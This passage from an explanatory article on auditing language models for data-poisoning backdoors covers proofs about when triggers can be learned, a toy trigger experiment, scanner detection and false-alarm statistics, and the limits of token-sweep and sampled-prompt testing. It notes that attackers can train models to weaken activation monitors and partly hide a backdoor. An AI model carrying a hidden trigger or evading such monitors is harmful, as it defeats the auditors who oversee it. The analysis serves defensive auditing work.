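These theorems don't show whether an auditor can detect a backdoor like Gaperon's. In the game, the attacker can choose any function in the class, including a deliberately scrambled one, whereas someone who poisons pretraining data can plant only what training will learn from the documents. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, although they find it plausible that a trained model could be hard to read in a looser sense. A data poisoner can also choose the trigger, which the game forbids, so the results that favour the defender don't apply directly either.

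Kaneko proved that data poisoning can't plant a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to install but impossible for everyone else to learn. The proof covers attacks in which the only information about the rule comes from which training inputs have the backdoor response. A training procedure that plants such a rule has learned it from examples, so anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers.

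In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, an input counted as a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised its triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

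The proof does not cover attacks in which the attacker also optimises the training texts to fit a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did to teach a model a trigger that never appeared in its data. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these is the remaining barrier, and it is the same problem that an auditor who does not know the trigger faced at the start. Ordinary text contains almost no triggers, so a detector trained on it could be right nearly every time by always predicting "no trigger".

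### How often a flag is right

Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of the backdoors that produce a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any rate up to about 21%.

This matters because most models are probably clean. If a share π of models is poisoned and the scanner detects a share d of those, the probability that a flagged model is really poisoned is

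πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Nobody knows how many models are poisoned, so the table uses an assumed rate of one in 1,000, along with the 88% detection rate. It shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate. The last column gives the number of clean models that would have to be tested with no false alarms to establish each false-alarm rate at 95% confidence.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 models | Chance that a flag is right | Clean models needed |
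|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 206 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | about 10 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 47% | 2,995 |

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also returns a string that the auditor can test. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor would test about 11 strings for every 1,000 models scanned. With a detector that returns only a score, the auditor would have 11 flagged models and no obvious way to tell which are backdoored.

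### What a clean result supports

A clean result lowers the odds that a model is poisoned by a factor that depends on the test:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

If an audit has a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a negative result multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by about 0.12. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of being poisoned before the audit would have a chance of about one in 8,000 after it.

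But the 88% comes from fine-tuned backdoors with fixed responses. If half of all real backdoors were of a kind the scanner can't detect, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor only to about one in 1,800. If the auditor is worried about a switch to French planted in pretraining, the result may hardly change the odds. Attackers can also train models to weaken activation monitors, and the attempt to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from activation matching partly succeeded. Detection rates measured on models that weren't trained to evade the test may therefore be too high.

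An auditor can place each of the 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary at the start of a fixed set of prompts and check the answers for harmful compliance. This can rule out any single token that reliably causes harmful compliance when placed at the start of those prompts. It can't rule out longer triggers, triggers placed elsewhere, or triggers that cause a different response.

Testing on ordinary prompts can also limit how high the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use could be. If an auditor runs 300,000 prompts sampled from real use and none produces a harmful answer, the true rate on such prompts is below about one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, provided that the auditor would recognise every harmful answer. Such a test could expose a backdoor that long conversations set off by accident, if the sample includes enough of them. It provides almost no evidence about how the model responds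 when someone who knows a rare trigger types it on purpose.
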